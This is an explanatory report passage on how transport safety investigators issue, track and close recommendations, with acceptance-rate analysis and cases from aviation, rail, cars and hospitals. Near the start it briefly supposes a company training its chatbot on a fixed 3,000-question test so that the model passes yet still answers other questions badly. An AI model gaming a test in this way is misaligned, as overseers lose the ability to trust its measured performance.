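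This recommendation does not address the other root cause in that example, training that favoured full, confident answers. That cause needs a separately numbered recommendation, because the company might fix one and refuse to fix the other. The second recommendation would also be harder to write, because an outside investigator would seldom know which change to the reward signals would work. The investigator would probably have to specify a result and leave the method to the company.

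Precise requests also have a drawback. If a company trained its model on the same 3,000 questions, the model could pass the test and still give bad answers to other questions, and the investigator would have trouble arguing that the company had not complied. This is another reason to print the finding next to the request, since the investigator can then object that the company followed the wording of the request without achieving its purpose.

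### How the NTSB chooses a status

After issuing a recommendation, the NTSB assigns it a status and revises that status as letters arrive. The official definitions of the statuses are in effect a procedure for deciding which one applies.

| Situation | Status |
|---|---|
| The NTSB has just issued the recommendation and has no adequate reply yet | Open—Await Response |
| A reply has come, but the Board's members have not approved the staff's evaluation | Open—Response Received |
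| The addressee plans to do what the NTSB asked | Open—Acceptable Response |
| The addressee plans something else that would meet the objective | Open—Acceptable Alternate Response |
| The addressee disagrees or is too slow, and the Board thinks it worth pressing | Open—Unacceptable Response |
| The addressee has done what the NTSB asked | Closed—Acceptable Action |
| The addressee has done something else that meets the objective | Closed—Acceptable Alternate Action |
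| The addressee has done more than the Board envisaged | Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action |
| The addressee disagrees, and further argument would change nothing | Closed—Unacceptable Action |
| The addressee never replied | Closed—Unacceptable Action/No Response Received |
| The addressee refuses, and the Board accepts its reasons | Closed—Reconsidered |
| Events have removed the need, or the company has gone out of business | Closed—No Longer Applicable |
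| A newer recommendation deals with the same issue better | Closed—Superseded |

A recommendation can be closed without the problem being fixed. In July 2019, the NTSB announced that it had closed eight recommendations connected with its list of priorities (NTSB, 2019). Recipients had done what it asked in four cases, found an acceptable alternative in one and exceeded the request in another. The NTSB closed the seventh with the response rated unacceptable, and the eighth because a newer recommendation, still open, had superseded it. The status "Open—Acceptable Response" can also mislead, since it means only that the Board finds the plan acceptable. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents and uses very similar statuses, counts an open response as acceptable only if it includes a written timetable, which the NTSB's definition doesn't mention.

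The Forest Service earned the rare "exceeds" status. In 2008 a helicopter crashed near Weaverville, California, killing nine people, seven of them firefighters. The firefighters' stiff leather gloves had made it hard to undo seat restraints and open emergency exits. The NTSB asked the Forest Service to revise its policies so that gloves were compatible with both. The Forest Service required snugger gloves and added glove fit and seatbelts to preflight briefings. It also required quick-release buckles in every helicopter it hires, which make escape easier whatever people are wearing. The NTSB closed the recommendation in February 2024, just over 13 years after adopting it.

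When the NTSB replaces a recommendation with a new one, it can also record its judgment of the response to the old one. *Previously Issued Recommendations Reclassified in This Report*, a page from the NTSB's report on the 2009 crash of a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo, New York, shows that the Board closed some older recommendations as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded". This meant that the response had been poor and the Board was making the request again in different words. If the Board recorded only "Superseded", an addressee could turn a bad record into a neutral one by waiting for the next accident.

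The NTSB decides the status of its own recommendations. Staff evaluate the recipient's reply and the Board's members approve the result, relying mainly on what the recipient sends them. Nearly all the definitions of a successful closure begin with the words "Response by recipient indicates", and none requires anyone to inspect an aircraft or interview a mechanic. Staff do read the documents, sometimes closely. When an association of crop-dusting pilots updated its safety guidelines, the NTSB reviewed the new text and judged it clear and detailed, but that review couldn't show how many pilots followed the guidelines.

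### When the addressee is right

"Reconsidered" is the only status in which the NTSB admits that it was wrong. The NTSB can use it when an addressee shows that the recommended action would not work or might create other problems. The definition does not include cost as a ground, which fits the NTSB's practice of leaving costs out of its recommendations.

If the investigator in the painkiller case had told the company to block every question about children's medicines, the company might reply that the block would also stop the chatbot from telling parents what to do about an overdose, and it might have logs to prove it. A system without a "reconsidered" status would have to record that refusal as a failure, so the company would have a reason to install a harmful block to avoid a recorded failure. The status gives addressees a reason to argue with evidence. It also makes the remaining refusals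 more informative, because the Board has considered their evidence and still disagrees.

The "reconsidered" label has two weaknesses. The first is that the Board judges whether its own recommendation was a mistake, and the definitions mention no appeal. The second is that the Board also uses the label when the addressee was already doing what it asked, or when it wrote to a party that couldn't carry out the action. In those cases the Board was wrong about the facts or the recipient, but its safety reasoning still stands. Finding out how often the NTSB's proposed remedies turn out to be bad ideas therefore requires reading the letters, not just counting "reconsidered" files.

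### Who has to reply

The federal statute on replies to NTSB recommendations requires only the Secretary of Transportation to answer. The Secretary must reply within 90 days, give reasons for any refusal, and provide a timetable for whatever the department agrees to adopt, in whole or in part. Each year the Secretary must also report to Congress and the NTSB on unfinished and refused recommendations about airline operations, and explain any missed deadline.

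An order by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), dated 28 July and replacing one from 1994, sets out how the department's agencies, including the FAA, must handle NTSB recommendations. They have 30 days to answer a recommendation that the NTSB marks as urgent. At least quarterly, they must meet with the NTSB and report to the department's policy office. They must also tell that office about serious disagreements, including any impasse over regulatory costs, so that the department's leaders are informed. The order requires an agency that will not adopt a recommendation to "identify barriers" that prevent it from doing so, whereas the statute uses the word "refuse". The softer wording may make no difference in practice, but an agency that lists barriers has not explicitly refused, which makes it harder to hold the agency to its answer.

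Companies have no equivalent duty. The NTSB asks them to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, and to send an update at least once a year until it closes the file. It tells them that "we can only make recommendations". If De Havilland Canada had ignored its letter, the most the NTSB could have done under its own procedure was record publicly that it had received no response. That puts some pressure on a manufacturer that sells to airlines and answers to regulators, but it would probably worry a small firm outside the public eye much less.

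Congress added another incentive in 2024, again only for government. The NTSB's report to Congress each July must list every recommendation to the Secretary or the head of the Coast Guard that it closed as unacceptable in the preceding 12 months. It does not have to list recommendations to manufacturers that it closed that way. The list must include any explanation from the addressee and from the Board, including why the Board found the addressee's alternative inadequate. PolicyRisk's *§1116 Reports, Studies, and Retrospective Reviews* reprints the statute. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* puts the list in its first appendix.

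Congress also requires the NTSB's chair to review all open recommendations at least every five years. The chair must decide whether to update, close or reissue each one in light of new technology or other changes, and must justify the decision. This protects addressees from requests that no longer make sense, and it stops the NTSB from keeping a recommendation open just to avoid admitting that it failed.

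### The public file

The NTSB keeps these files in CAROL (Case Analysis and Reporting Online), a free public database of every recommendation it has issued since 1967. Each recommendation has an identifier such as A-23-6, where A stands for aviation, 23 for the year the Board adopted it, and 6 for its place in that year's aviation series. The 2024 law requires a free online database of recommendations and the Secretary's responses. Before then, the law entitled the public only to copies "at reasonable cost".

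The most useful part is the correspondence. Anyone can search the text of the NTSB's letters and the replies, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions*. A file starts with the letter that delivered the recommendation, and may include relevant letters from organisations that never received the recommendation and the NTSB's comments on other agencies' proposed rules. It also records each time the NTSB repeated the recommendation because a later investigation found the same problem. An outsider can therefore follow an argument over several years and judge which side had the stronger case, which they couldn't do from the recommendation's status alone.

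Two features can mislead a casual user. The addressee field is free text, so the same organisation may appear under several names. And when a recommendation has several recipients, its overall status is the most common status among those whose files are still open. In the NTSB's example, five recipients have open files. Two have given acceptable responses, one has given an unacceptable response and two are in other stages, so the overall status is "Open—Acceptable Response". Once every file has closed, the overall status is the most common one among all recipients. If two manufacturers made a change and a third refused, the overall status would be "Closed—Acceptable Action". The third manufacturer's customers would need to check its individual status, because the refusal would appear only there.

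### Canada, the European Union and British railways

Other investigators have arranged the same work differently, and each of these three systems does something better than the NTSB's.

Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB) rates a response by how far it deals with the underlying hazard, which the TSB calls a safety deficiency. A response is "Fully Satisfactory" if the action taken will substantially reduce or eliminate the deficiency, and "Satisfactory Intent" if planned action would do so but has not yet progressed far enough to lower the risk. It is "Satisfactory in Part" if the action will reduce the deficiency, but not substantially, and "Unsatisfactory" if nobody has done or proposed anything that would help. The TSB uses "Unable to Assess" if the response contains too little information to judge.

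The Canadian scale makes it harder to get the top rating just by doing what a recommendation literally says. The NTSB judged that the notice about moisture seals complied with A-23-7. An assessor using the Canadian scale would have had to ask how much a notice does to get seals off aircraft, and might well have rated it only "Satisfactory in Part". Although the rating is still usually an expert's forecast rather than a measurement, it is rightly about how much the action will reduce the hazard.

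The European Union has the best rules on replies to recommendations. Article 18 of Regulation 996/2010, which governs civil aviation investigations, gives the addressee of a recommendation 90 days to report what it has done or is considering, how long that will take, or why it will do nothing. This applies to every addressee, including manufacturers as well as regulators. The investigator then has 60 days to tell the addressee whether the reply is adequate, and must give reasons if it disagrees with a decision to take no action. Neither the U.S. Code's section on replies nor the Transportation Department's order sets a deadline for the NTSB to respond to a reply. However, the European rule requires only an answer, and a company can comply for the time being by replying that it is considering the matter.

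In Britain, the rail safety regulator follows up on recommendations made after railway accidents. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch generally addresses its recommendations to this regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, which passes them to the companies that would need to act. The regulator must make sure that the companies consider each recommendation and, where appropriate, act on it. Within 12 months, it must also report to the investigators what the companies have done or will do, or why they will do nothing. Companies have more reason to answer the regulator than the investigators, because the regulator can inspect them and take enforcement action. The regulator's inspectors also visit railways as part of their normal work, so the investigators don't have to rely only on written replies to judge what has been done.

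The British arrangement would work badly where the regulator is part of the problem. After the collision near Washington, the NTSB sent 33 of its 50 recommendations to the FAA. If the FAA had also had to report on whether recipients responded properly, it would mostly have been reporting on itself.

### What closure certifies

In all of these systems, an investigator who closes a recommendation as acceptable normally certifies only that the addressee took an action. This is a weakness, because the action may not have reduced the risk.

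The Beta Offshore recommendation, though well worded, is an example of one that the NTSB closed once the audit it had asked for was done. PHMSA finished its inspection in March 2024 and in August asked the NTSB to close the recommendation, which it did on 9 October. PHMSA did not issue its order until 25 October. The order cited two violations, both for failing to complete required drug and alcohol tests after an accident. The NTSB may have known from PHMSA's letter what the inspectors had found, but nothing in PHMSA's account shows whether Beta's testing improved afterwards.

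The NTSB's other pipeline recommendation that year addressed the risk less directly. It asked PHMSA to publish a bulletin encouraging pipeline operators to adopt safety management systems, based on a voluntary standard that the industry had written in response to a 2012 NTSB recommendation. PHMSA published the bulletin in March 2025 and told Congress that it had thereby implemented the recommendation. This is true, because the recommendation required only that PHMSA publish the bulletin, whether or not any operator read it. PHMSA's report does not include the number of operators that had adopted such a system.

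Requests for research can close in the same way. After a helicopter crash in Calabasas, California, killed nine people in 2020, the NTSB asked the FAA to work out which simulators best teach pilots to cope with losing their sense of direction in cloud, and publish the results. A working group produced the report, and the NTSB closed the recommendation as acceptable while the FAA was still deciding what to do about the group's advice.

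There are good reasons for this. Serious accidents are rare, so their absence after a fix proves little. If crashes like the one at Mutiny Bay happened once in 30 years on average, there would be about an 85% chance of five years without one even if nobody had changed anything. Homendy concedes in the NTSB's 2025 report that the agency's full impact can be hard to quantify, because it measures success in what does not occur. Recipients of recommendations also need an end point, since a manufacturer that has rewritten its manual as asked can't reasonably be expected to wait decades for credit. And a bulletin may be the most that an investigator can get from a regulator unwilling to write a rule.

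Some checking is still possible after closure. The CSB's *Recommendation Statuses* page mentions a periodic survey of major closed recommendations to find out whether recipients are still doing what they agreed to do. This would show if a company had dropped a procedure after the investigators left, but not if the procedure was being followed and didn't help.

To tell whether a fix has worked, an investigator needs to track an event more common than crashes. For the Otter, that could be inspectors finding lock rings loose or missing. In 2022, the FAA required operators to send in the results of the first inspection. Transport Canada's 2024 directive requires them to report any movement of the ring, or of the paint mark that shows whether the nut has turned. Those reports would in time show whether the parts were still working loose. In 2025, the FAA proposed its own version for American aircraft,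 which would require the second lock but not the reports.

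## Counting how often recommendations are followed, refused or ignored

The NTSB publishes the status of every recommendation, so anyone can calculate how often recipients do what it asks. The rate usually reported is about 82%. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives an acceptance rate of 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008, and the rate never rose above 82.5% in between. The agency's 2025 annual report still gives 82%. The rate is so steady that it is almost certainly a running total since 1967, which one bad year would barely change.

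It is less clear which recommendations the 82% covers. The NTSB told Congress in that annual report that addressees had carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it had closed. But the NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* applies the same 82% to all 15,682 recommendations it had issued, including 1,143 that were still open. The two versions differ by roughly 2,200 in the number of recommendations carried out. The first is probably right, since an open recommendation has no final outcome yet.

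Figures for a single year are even easier to misread. In 2025 the NTSB issued 131 recommendations, closed 113 as acceptable and closed 12 as unacceptable. Dividing 113 by 131 gives 86%, but this is not a meaningful acceptance rate, because recommendations closed in 2025 may date from years earlier. The agency also counts each recommendation it issues once, however many parties receive it, but counts a closure once for each recipient. Counting by recipient, the total issued in 2025 was 302.

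A sounder calculation divides the 113 acceptable closures by the 125 recommendations that the NTSB closed as either acceptable or unacceptable, which gives 90%. That rate is high, but addressees completed far fewer recommendations than usual that year. The NTSB had averaged 188 acceptable closures a year from 2021 to 2025.

The figures for federal transport agencies show a more serious problem with acceptance rates.

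| Agency | Closed acceptable, 2025 | Closed unacceptable, 2025 | Open with an unacceptable response, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration | 3 | 0 | 6 |
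| Federal Transit Administration | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Office of the Secretary of Transportation | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 36 | 7 | 197 |

NHTSA, which regulates car safety, had a perfect acceptance rate in 2025, with five recommendations closed as acceptable and none refused. It also had 62 open recommendations to which the NTSB considered its response unacceptable, more than any other agency. An acceptance rate based on closures excludes all 62 for as long as the NTSB thinks they are worth pursuing. The FAA looks worse, with 9 out of 15 accepted, partly because the NTSB gave up on six recommendations to the agency that year.

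Everyone else, including companies, states and trade associations, accounted for 77 acceptable closures and five unacceptable ones, so 94% were acceptable. The NTSB tends to ask regulators for new rules, which are much harder to produce than the changes it asks manufacturers to make to their own products and manuals. The figures therefore don't show that companies care more about safety than regulators do.

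### Four rates from the same 187 recommendations

Tracking what happened to every recommendation issued in one period avoids most of these problems. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, did this for the 187 aviation recommendations the NTSB issued from 2015 to 2019. By 31 January 2025, the NTSB had closed 80 as acceptable and 29 as unacceptable. It had closed another nine without judging the addressee, four because it had reconsidered and five because the addressee no longer existed. Of the 69 still open, 55 had an acceptable response and 14 an unacceptable one.

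| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all the recommendations ended acceptably? | 80 ÷ 187 | 43% |
| What share of the closed ones did? | 80 ÷ 118 | 68% |
| What share of those closed with a verdict did? | 80 ÷ 109 | 73% |
| What share of all of them stood as unacceptable, open or closed? | (29 + 14) ÷ 187 | 23% |

All four figures are correct. An NTSB official who wanted to look effective could quote 73%, and a critic of the FAA could quote 43%, although getting 43% requires counting 55 recommendations with acceptable plans as failures.

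The final acceptance rate depends on how the 69 open cases end. Excluding the nine cases without a verdict, it would be 45% if none of the 69 ended acceptably and 84% if all of them did. If each ended the way the NTSB rated it in January 2025, the rate would be 76%, slightly below the historical 82% for all kinds of transport. The NTSB addressed 131 of the 187 recommendations to the FAA, so this sample consists mostly of requests to a regulator.

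The recommendations also took a long time to close. Roggow sorted the 118 closed ones by duration into three nearly equal groups, and the middle group ran from 958 to 1,766 days, so about a third took more than 4.8 years. This understates the wait because it excludes the recommendations that were still open, all of which were more than five years old. With those included, only about 79 of the 187 had closed within 4.8 years, so most stayed open longer than that.

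A recommendation can be closed long after it is carried out. In 2018 the NTSB urgently asked the FAA to ban open-door passenger flights that used harnesses people couldn't release quickly. The FAA issued the ban in three days, but the NTSB didn't close the recommendation until day 129. A fair measure of speed would record the dates of both the action and the closure.

The NTSB also repeated some recommendations after later accidents. Three from 2016 concerned charter and commuter operators. A-16-034 asked the FAA to require flight data recorders on their aircraft, A-16-035 asked it to require programmes for analysing the data, and A-16-036 asked it to require safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and controlling risks. The NTSB repeated them five, six and seven times respectively. It closed A-16-036 as a success in August 2024, after the FAA extended its rule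 on safety management systems to these operators. The other two were still open in January 2025, with unacceptable responses.

Roggow also classified each recommendation by the kind of problem it addressed. Company management, staffing and regulation featured in 18 of the 29 refusals, but also in more than half of all the recommendations, so rates are more informative than counts. Across open and closed cases, again leaving out the nine without a verdict, 24% of the recommendations had the status "unacceptable". The share was 43% (16 of 37) for recommendations about people's experience and knowledge, 37% (13 of 35) for those about training, and only 20% (7 of 35) for those about how people interact with equipment.

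This difference is surprising if organizations refuse recommendations mainly because of cost, since changing a training course is usually less expensive than changing an aircraft. The NTSB once asked the FAA and three companies that run control towers under contract to use recent midair collisions as examples in training air traffic controllers. The companies did so to the NTSB's satisfaction, but the FAA did not. However, the numbers are small, the categories overlap, and Roggow did all the coding himself and ran no statistical tests. Manufacturers also received many of the hardware requests, so the difference may depend more on who received the request than on the kind of change requested.

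### Positive train control

Positive train control tracks a train's position and speed and applies the brakes if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. The NTSB began urging such automatic protection after two commuter trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, killing four people. In 1990 it put the idea on its first Most Wanted List, an annual list of the improvements it considered most pressing. American railways did not finish installing the system where the law required it until December 2020.

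The Federal Railroad Administration had a serious argument for not ordering the system sooner. In 2010, when it wrote the rules Congress had demanded, it estimated that the system would cost $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over 20 years, about 20 times the $440 million to $674 million it would bring in safety benefits.

The NTSB's own count is weak evidence against this. The agency lists more than 150 accidents since 1969 that positive train control could have prevented. They killed over 300 people, or about six a year. Even at $10 million per life, preventing six deaths a year for 20 years would be worth $1.2 billion. Preventing injuries and damage would add to that, but probably not enough to close the gap. Most people who die on American railways are trespassers or road users at crossings, whom the system does not protect, so the same money might have saved more lives elsewhere.

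In September 2008, a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The commuter train's driver had been sending text messages. Within weeks, Congress passed a law requiring positive train control on many main lines by the end of 2015. It later extended the deadline to 2018, and to 2020 for railways that met certain conditions. Speeding trains derailed in Philadelphia in 2015 and near DuPont, Washington, in 2017, on track where the system was not yet working, killing eleven people in all.

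In an acceptance rate, a recommendation that takes decades counts the same as the harness ban that took three days.

### The 50 recommendations after the Washington collision

Before the January 2025 midair collision near Washington, an airliner had come within 200 feet of a helicopter. After that near miss, a working group on helicopter traffic around the airport recommended moving or removing Route 4, the helicopter route later involved in the collision. The FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

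After the crash, the FAA quickly addressed the most immediate danger. It restricted helicopters over the river that month and in February temporarily stopped relying on pilots to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart by sight, according to the FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair*. In March the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations, and the FAA closed the stretch of Route 4 that the NTSB had identified. These measures were local and needed little new equipment.

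The NTSB asked for much more in the 33 recommendations it sent the FAA in February 2026. In May the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told senators that the agency was making progress on 19 of 35 recommendations. The 35 presumably include the two urgent ones. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Administrator Bedford Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements* (2026) lists work on controller staffing and data sharing among the 19. Bedford conceded that "we can do better", and AIN (2026), an aviation news service, noted that the NTSB might not accept the FAA's approach to many of the recommendations.

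In September the NTSB rated the FAA's responses to 11 of the 33 recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). One of the 11 concerned ADS-B In, the cockpit display of nearby traffic, which the FAA had not agreed to make compulsory. Homendy said the display could have alerted the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before the collision. The other 22 responses were not necessarily successes, since some may have been only plans. The Transportation Department's inspector general, who also received a recommendation, agreed to audit the safety culture of the FAA's air traffic organisation, according to The Air Current.

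Meanwhile, Congress was working on two bills. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act unanimously in December 2025, and the House passed the ALERT Act in April 2026, according to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*. The NTSB (2026) had objected in February that the ALERT Act, as introduced, left out many of its recommendations, including the requirement for ADS-B In. The version the House passed was meant to address all 50.

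On 17 November 2026, the leaders of the two transport committees agreed that civil aircraft already required to broadcast their position would also have to receive other aircraft's positions. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that they had not agreed on military aircraft. On 7 December, they announced a final text that covers both civil and military aircraft.

Under this text, the military could no longer use an exemption for sensitive government missions to hide its aircraft's positions on routine flights, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The FAA would have a year to update its rules to match, and auditors would compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change. The comparison is unusual and valuable because it would show whether behaviour had changed as well as the rules. When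 the leaders announced the deal, they expected Congress to include the measure in a year-end package, with a vote likely that week, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026).

If ADS-B In becomes a legal requirement, it will do so about 18 years after the NTSB recommended it in 2008, and the equipment will still have to be installed. The law would also leave the FAA to decide details that affect how well the fix works. The main American pilots' union wants displays built into the cockpit, with audible alerts, and opposes relying on the portable receivers that many private pilots use.

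### Tesla's silence

Tesla's case is the closest of these to an AI developer receiving recommendations about its own product. In May 2016 a Tesla near Williston, Florida, drove under a truck crossing the road, killing the car's driver. Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and controlling speed under a driver's supervision, was on. In September 2017 the NTSB sent two recommendations to Tesla and five other carmakers with similar systems: BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Volkswagen and Volvo. The first was to restrict each system to the conditions it was designed for. The second was to find better ways to detect when drivers weren't paying attention and warn them.

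The other five replied and described what they planned to do. In February 2020, at a meeting about another fatal Autopilot crash, this one in Mountain View, California, the NTSB's chairman said that Tesla had not answered in 881 days. By then a driver in Delray Beach, Florida, had died in a crash very similar to the first, in which a car with Autopilot on again went under a crossing truck. In October 2021 Homendy wrote to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that the company still had not formally responded.

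In 2021 Tesla began using a camera inside the car to check whether drivers were watching the road, which partly addresses the second recommendation. The five letters from the other carmakers don't prove that their systems became safer. But because Tesla never replied, there was no public exchange about whether its camera was good enough, or why it thought Autopilot should keep working on roads it wasn't designed for. If Tesla had a good objection to the first recommendation, the NTSB had no chance to consider it and perhaps withdraw the request.

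### Why addressees refuse

Cost explains a good deal of why recommendations aren't followed, especially by regulators. Under a 1993 presidential order, American agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of major rules and generally issue them only if the benefits justify the costs. A court can strike down a rule that an agency has not properly justified. Another order, from January 2025, told agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. The NTSB doesn't face these constraints, so it sometimes recommends measures that a regulator could not lawfully or sensibly impose.

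Yet cost hardly appears in the seven federal refusals that the NTSB had to explain to Congress for 2025. In five of the six FAA cases, the FAA said it had already dealt with the problem, and the NTSB disagreed.

One of these refusals concerned commercial air tours, some of which fly under looser rules than other passenger services. The NTSB wanted a single set of national standards, but the FAA pointed to its 2024 rule on safety management systems, which had also satisfied recommendation A-16-036. The NTSB replied that such a system was no substitute for standards. The NTSB seems right, since a procedure for managing risks does not remove an exception from the rules. In another case, the NTSB had asked the FAA to alert its inspectors to the risks of upheaval at an airline, such as a merger or heavy staff turnover. The FAA said a daily bulletin had told all its employees about the accident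 behind the recommendation. The NTSB answered that the bulletin predated the recommendation and did not mention those risks. The FAA could have covered them in a second bulletin with little effort.

These cases look more like disagreements about what counts as a fix than about money. Cost may still be behind some of them, because it is easier for an agency to write "we have already done this" than "this is too expensive". The public summaries don't contain enough information to tell.

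The obstacle in the sixth FAA case was a restriction on outside communications during rulemaking. The NTSB wanted aircraft makers to guard against mechanics crossing the wires of the anti-skid brakes. The FAA was writing a rule on the subject and said that its department's guidance prevented it from discussing the NTSB's comments by letter. It then published a rule that did not meet the NTSB's concerns. The restriction was meant to keep rulemaking fair, but it also stopped the two agencies from arguing the point while the FAA could still change the text.

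The recipient of a recommendation may also lack the authority to act on it. The seventh refusal concerned a 2012 request that the Coast Guard change how it tests civilian staff for drugs and alcohol after accidents, "seeking appropriate legislative authority if necessary". The NTSB evidently suspected that the Coast Guard might need Congress's permission. The same problem arose with military aircraft after the Washington collision, so the armed services committees had to join the negotiations.

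Companies may also stay silent because of liability. Tesla has said little about why it didn't reply, so this is partly guesswork, but a letter promising to restrict Autopilot would have helped anyone suing over an earlier crash. Federal law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of damages suits, and courts generally won't accept a later safety improvement as proof that the earlier product was defective. Neither protection clearly covers a company's letters to the NTSB, which the agency publishes. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore make the change and say nothing, which is roughly what Tesla did with the camera. Liability can't be the whole explanation, though, because the other five carmakers faced the same law and replied.

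Regulators also complain that the NTSB seldom helps them choose among its recommendations, and this complaint deserves more attention than it gets. Homendy said in July 2026 that all 50 recommendations "must be implemented" to prevent another such collision. She has also said that ADS-B In on both aircraft would have prevented this one. If so, preventing an exact repeat doesn't require the other 49. They are worth having because the next collision may involve a broken receiver or a different airport, but some must matter more than others, and an agency with limited staff needs to know which.

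### What moved the holdouts

Congress has been the most effective force in these cases. Once it requires a measure by law, the regulator no longer has to show that the benefits exceed the costs and only has to decide how to carry it out. The railway regulator went ahead with positive train control even though it had published an estimate that the costs would be 20 times the benefits.

Congress mostly acted after another accident. The arguments for positive train control changed little between August and October 2008, but in that time 25 people died at Chatsworth. The recommendation on ADS-B In was made more than 16 years before the collision near Washington.

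Publicity on its own seems weaker. Positive train control had been on the Most Wanted List for 18 years when Congress acted. The NTSB dropped the list after 2023 and now highlights recommendations that addressees have recently carried out. This may please addressees who cooperate, but it puts less pressure on those who don't. Strong language in letters doesn't appear to have much effect either. Roggow found about twice as many very negative words in the correspondence on unacceptable cases as in the rest, but the refusals more likely caused the anger than the other way around.

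Publicity works better when someone keeps using it to press for change. The families of the people killed near Washington travelled repeatedly to the Capitol to push for the bill, and lawmakers from both parties supported them. In Tesla's case, the effective pressure came from NHTSA, which can order recalls and whose investigation led to a recall of Autopilot in December 2023.

None of this helps much with hazards that kill a few people at a time. Charter and commuter aircraft are mostly small, so a single crash seldom draws as much attention as Chatsworth or the Washington collision did. That may be part of why the NTSB has asked six times for flight data recorders on those aircraft and is still waiting.

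## Telling a root-cause fix from a patch or a shift of blame

Several of the FAA's refusals depended on whether something it had already done counted as a fix. Hospitals often face the same question, and many use a ranking of remedies called the action hierarchy to answer it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national hospital network, did the original work on the categories, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Action hierarchy tool*. The ranking is now part of the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *RCA2*, American guidance on investigating harm to patients.

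Strong actions change the equipment, the building or the process so that safety doesn't depend on people paying attention. One example in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool* is replacing the revolving doors at a hospital's main entrance with powered sliding or swinging doors to reduce patient falls. Intermediate actions, such as extra staff, checklists and software changes, make mistakes less likely but still depend on people. Weak actions mostly tell people to take more care. They include training, warning labels, new policies, and double checks in which one person calculates a dose and another reviews it.

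Nearly all of the eye-surgery hospital's actions after its first wrong lens implant, including the protocol and the poster, were weak by this ranking. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement accepts weak actions as temporary measures and says they are often necessary to make expectations clear. But it wants at least one strong or intermediate action for every cause investigators identify.

### How often hospitals choose weak actions

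Hibbert and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 investigations of very serious incidents in public hospitals in Victoria, Australia. They rated 8% strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. Of the investigations, 72% produced no strong recommendations.

The figures look worse in Hong Kong, where Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, covered two years of reports from 43 public hospitals and institutes. They rated 2% of 760 recommendations strong, 15% medium and 82% weak, and about three in five concerned training and education. Kellogg and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, reviewed 302 investigations over eight years at one American academic hospital. The most common remedies were training (20%), changing a process (just under 20%) and reinforcing an existing policy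 (15%).

The Australian and Hong Kong percentages aren't strictly comparable, because graders disagree about the boundaries between tiers. A newer study, *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, rates changes to policies and guidelines as medium, whereas the Institute for Healthcare Improvement rates a new policy as weak. A hospital could therefore improve its score considerably by choosing a more generous version of the scale. But training is weak on both versions, and strong actions are rare in both Australia and Hong Kong.

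Investigating teams probably choose weak actions partly because those are the ones they can carry out. A few clinicians can rewrite a policy within a week, but they can't rebuild an entrance or change the software their hospital buys. Health workers interviewed for *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* also said that heavy workloads and lack of time limit the quality of recommendations.

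The main criticism of the hierarchy is that it grades an action by its type, and hardly anyone checks the grade against results. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care* reviewed 11 articles on hospital investigations. Only two included the hospitals' own judgments of how good their recommendations were. In one, local managers rated 277 completed actions, calling 84% "better" or "much better" and none "worse". Managers are not very demanding judges of changes in their own departments. None of the 11 articles gave comprehensive figures on whether incidents recurred, although Kellogg and colleagues found that similar ones happened again despite repeated investigations.

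American guidance allows this gap. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, wants every action to have at least a process measure, to confirm that staff carried it out, or an outcome measure, to determine whether it worked. A hospital can therefore meet the requirement by recording how many nurses attended a class, without finding out whether the class prevented anything.

The hierarchy is best treated as a prediction of how well a fix will work. It is plausible because people forget and get tired, and new staff arrive who missed the training. But a locked cabinet stops working once somebody props it open, and a well-timed warning may work better than its tier suggests.

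### The moral crumple zone

Weak actions also tend to imply that someone is to blame. If the remedy for an incident is to retrain the nurse, most people will assume that the nurse caused it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how this happens when a machine does most of the work. It studies both accidents and the news coverage of them, and its cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447.

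A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can play a similar role by taking the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails. But a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary by EPIC, an ethnographers' organisation.

Blame can shift to the operator without anyone intending it. The operator is visible and had a last chance to intervene, whereas the engineers and managers made their decisions months earlier and in groups. Remote assistants who answer questions from driverless cars are similarly exposed, as in a Waymo case involving a wrong answer. Employees who edit system prompts are too, since xAI has attributed failures of its chatbot Grok to unauthorised prompt changes.

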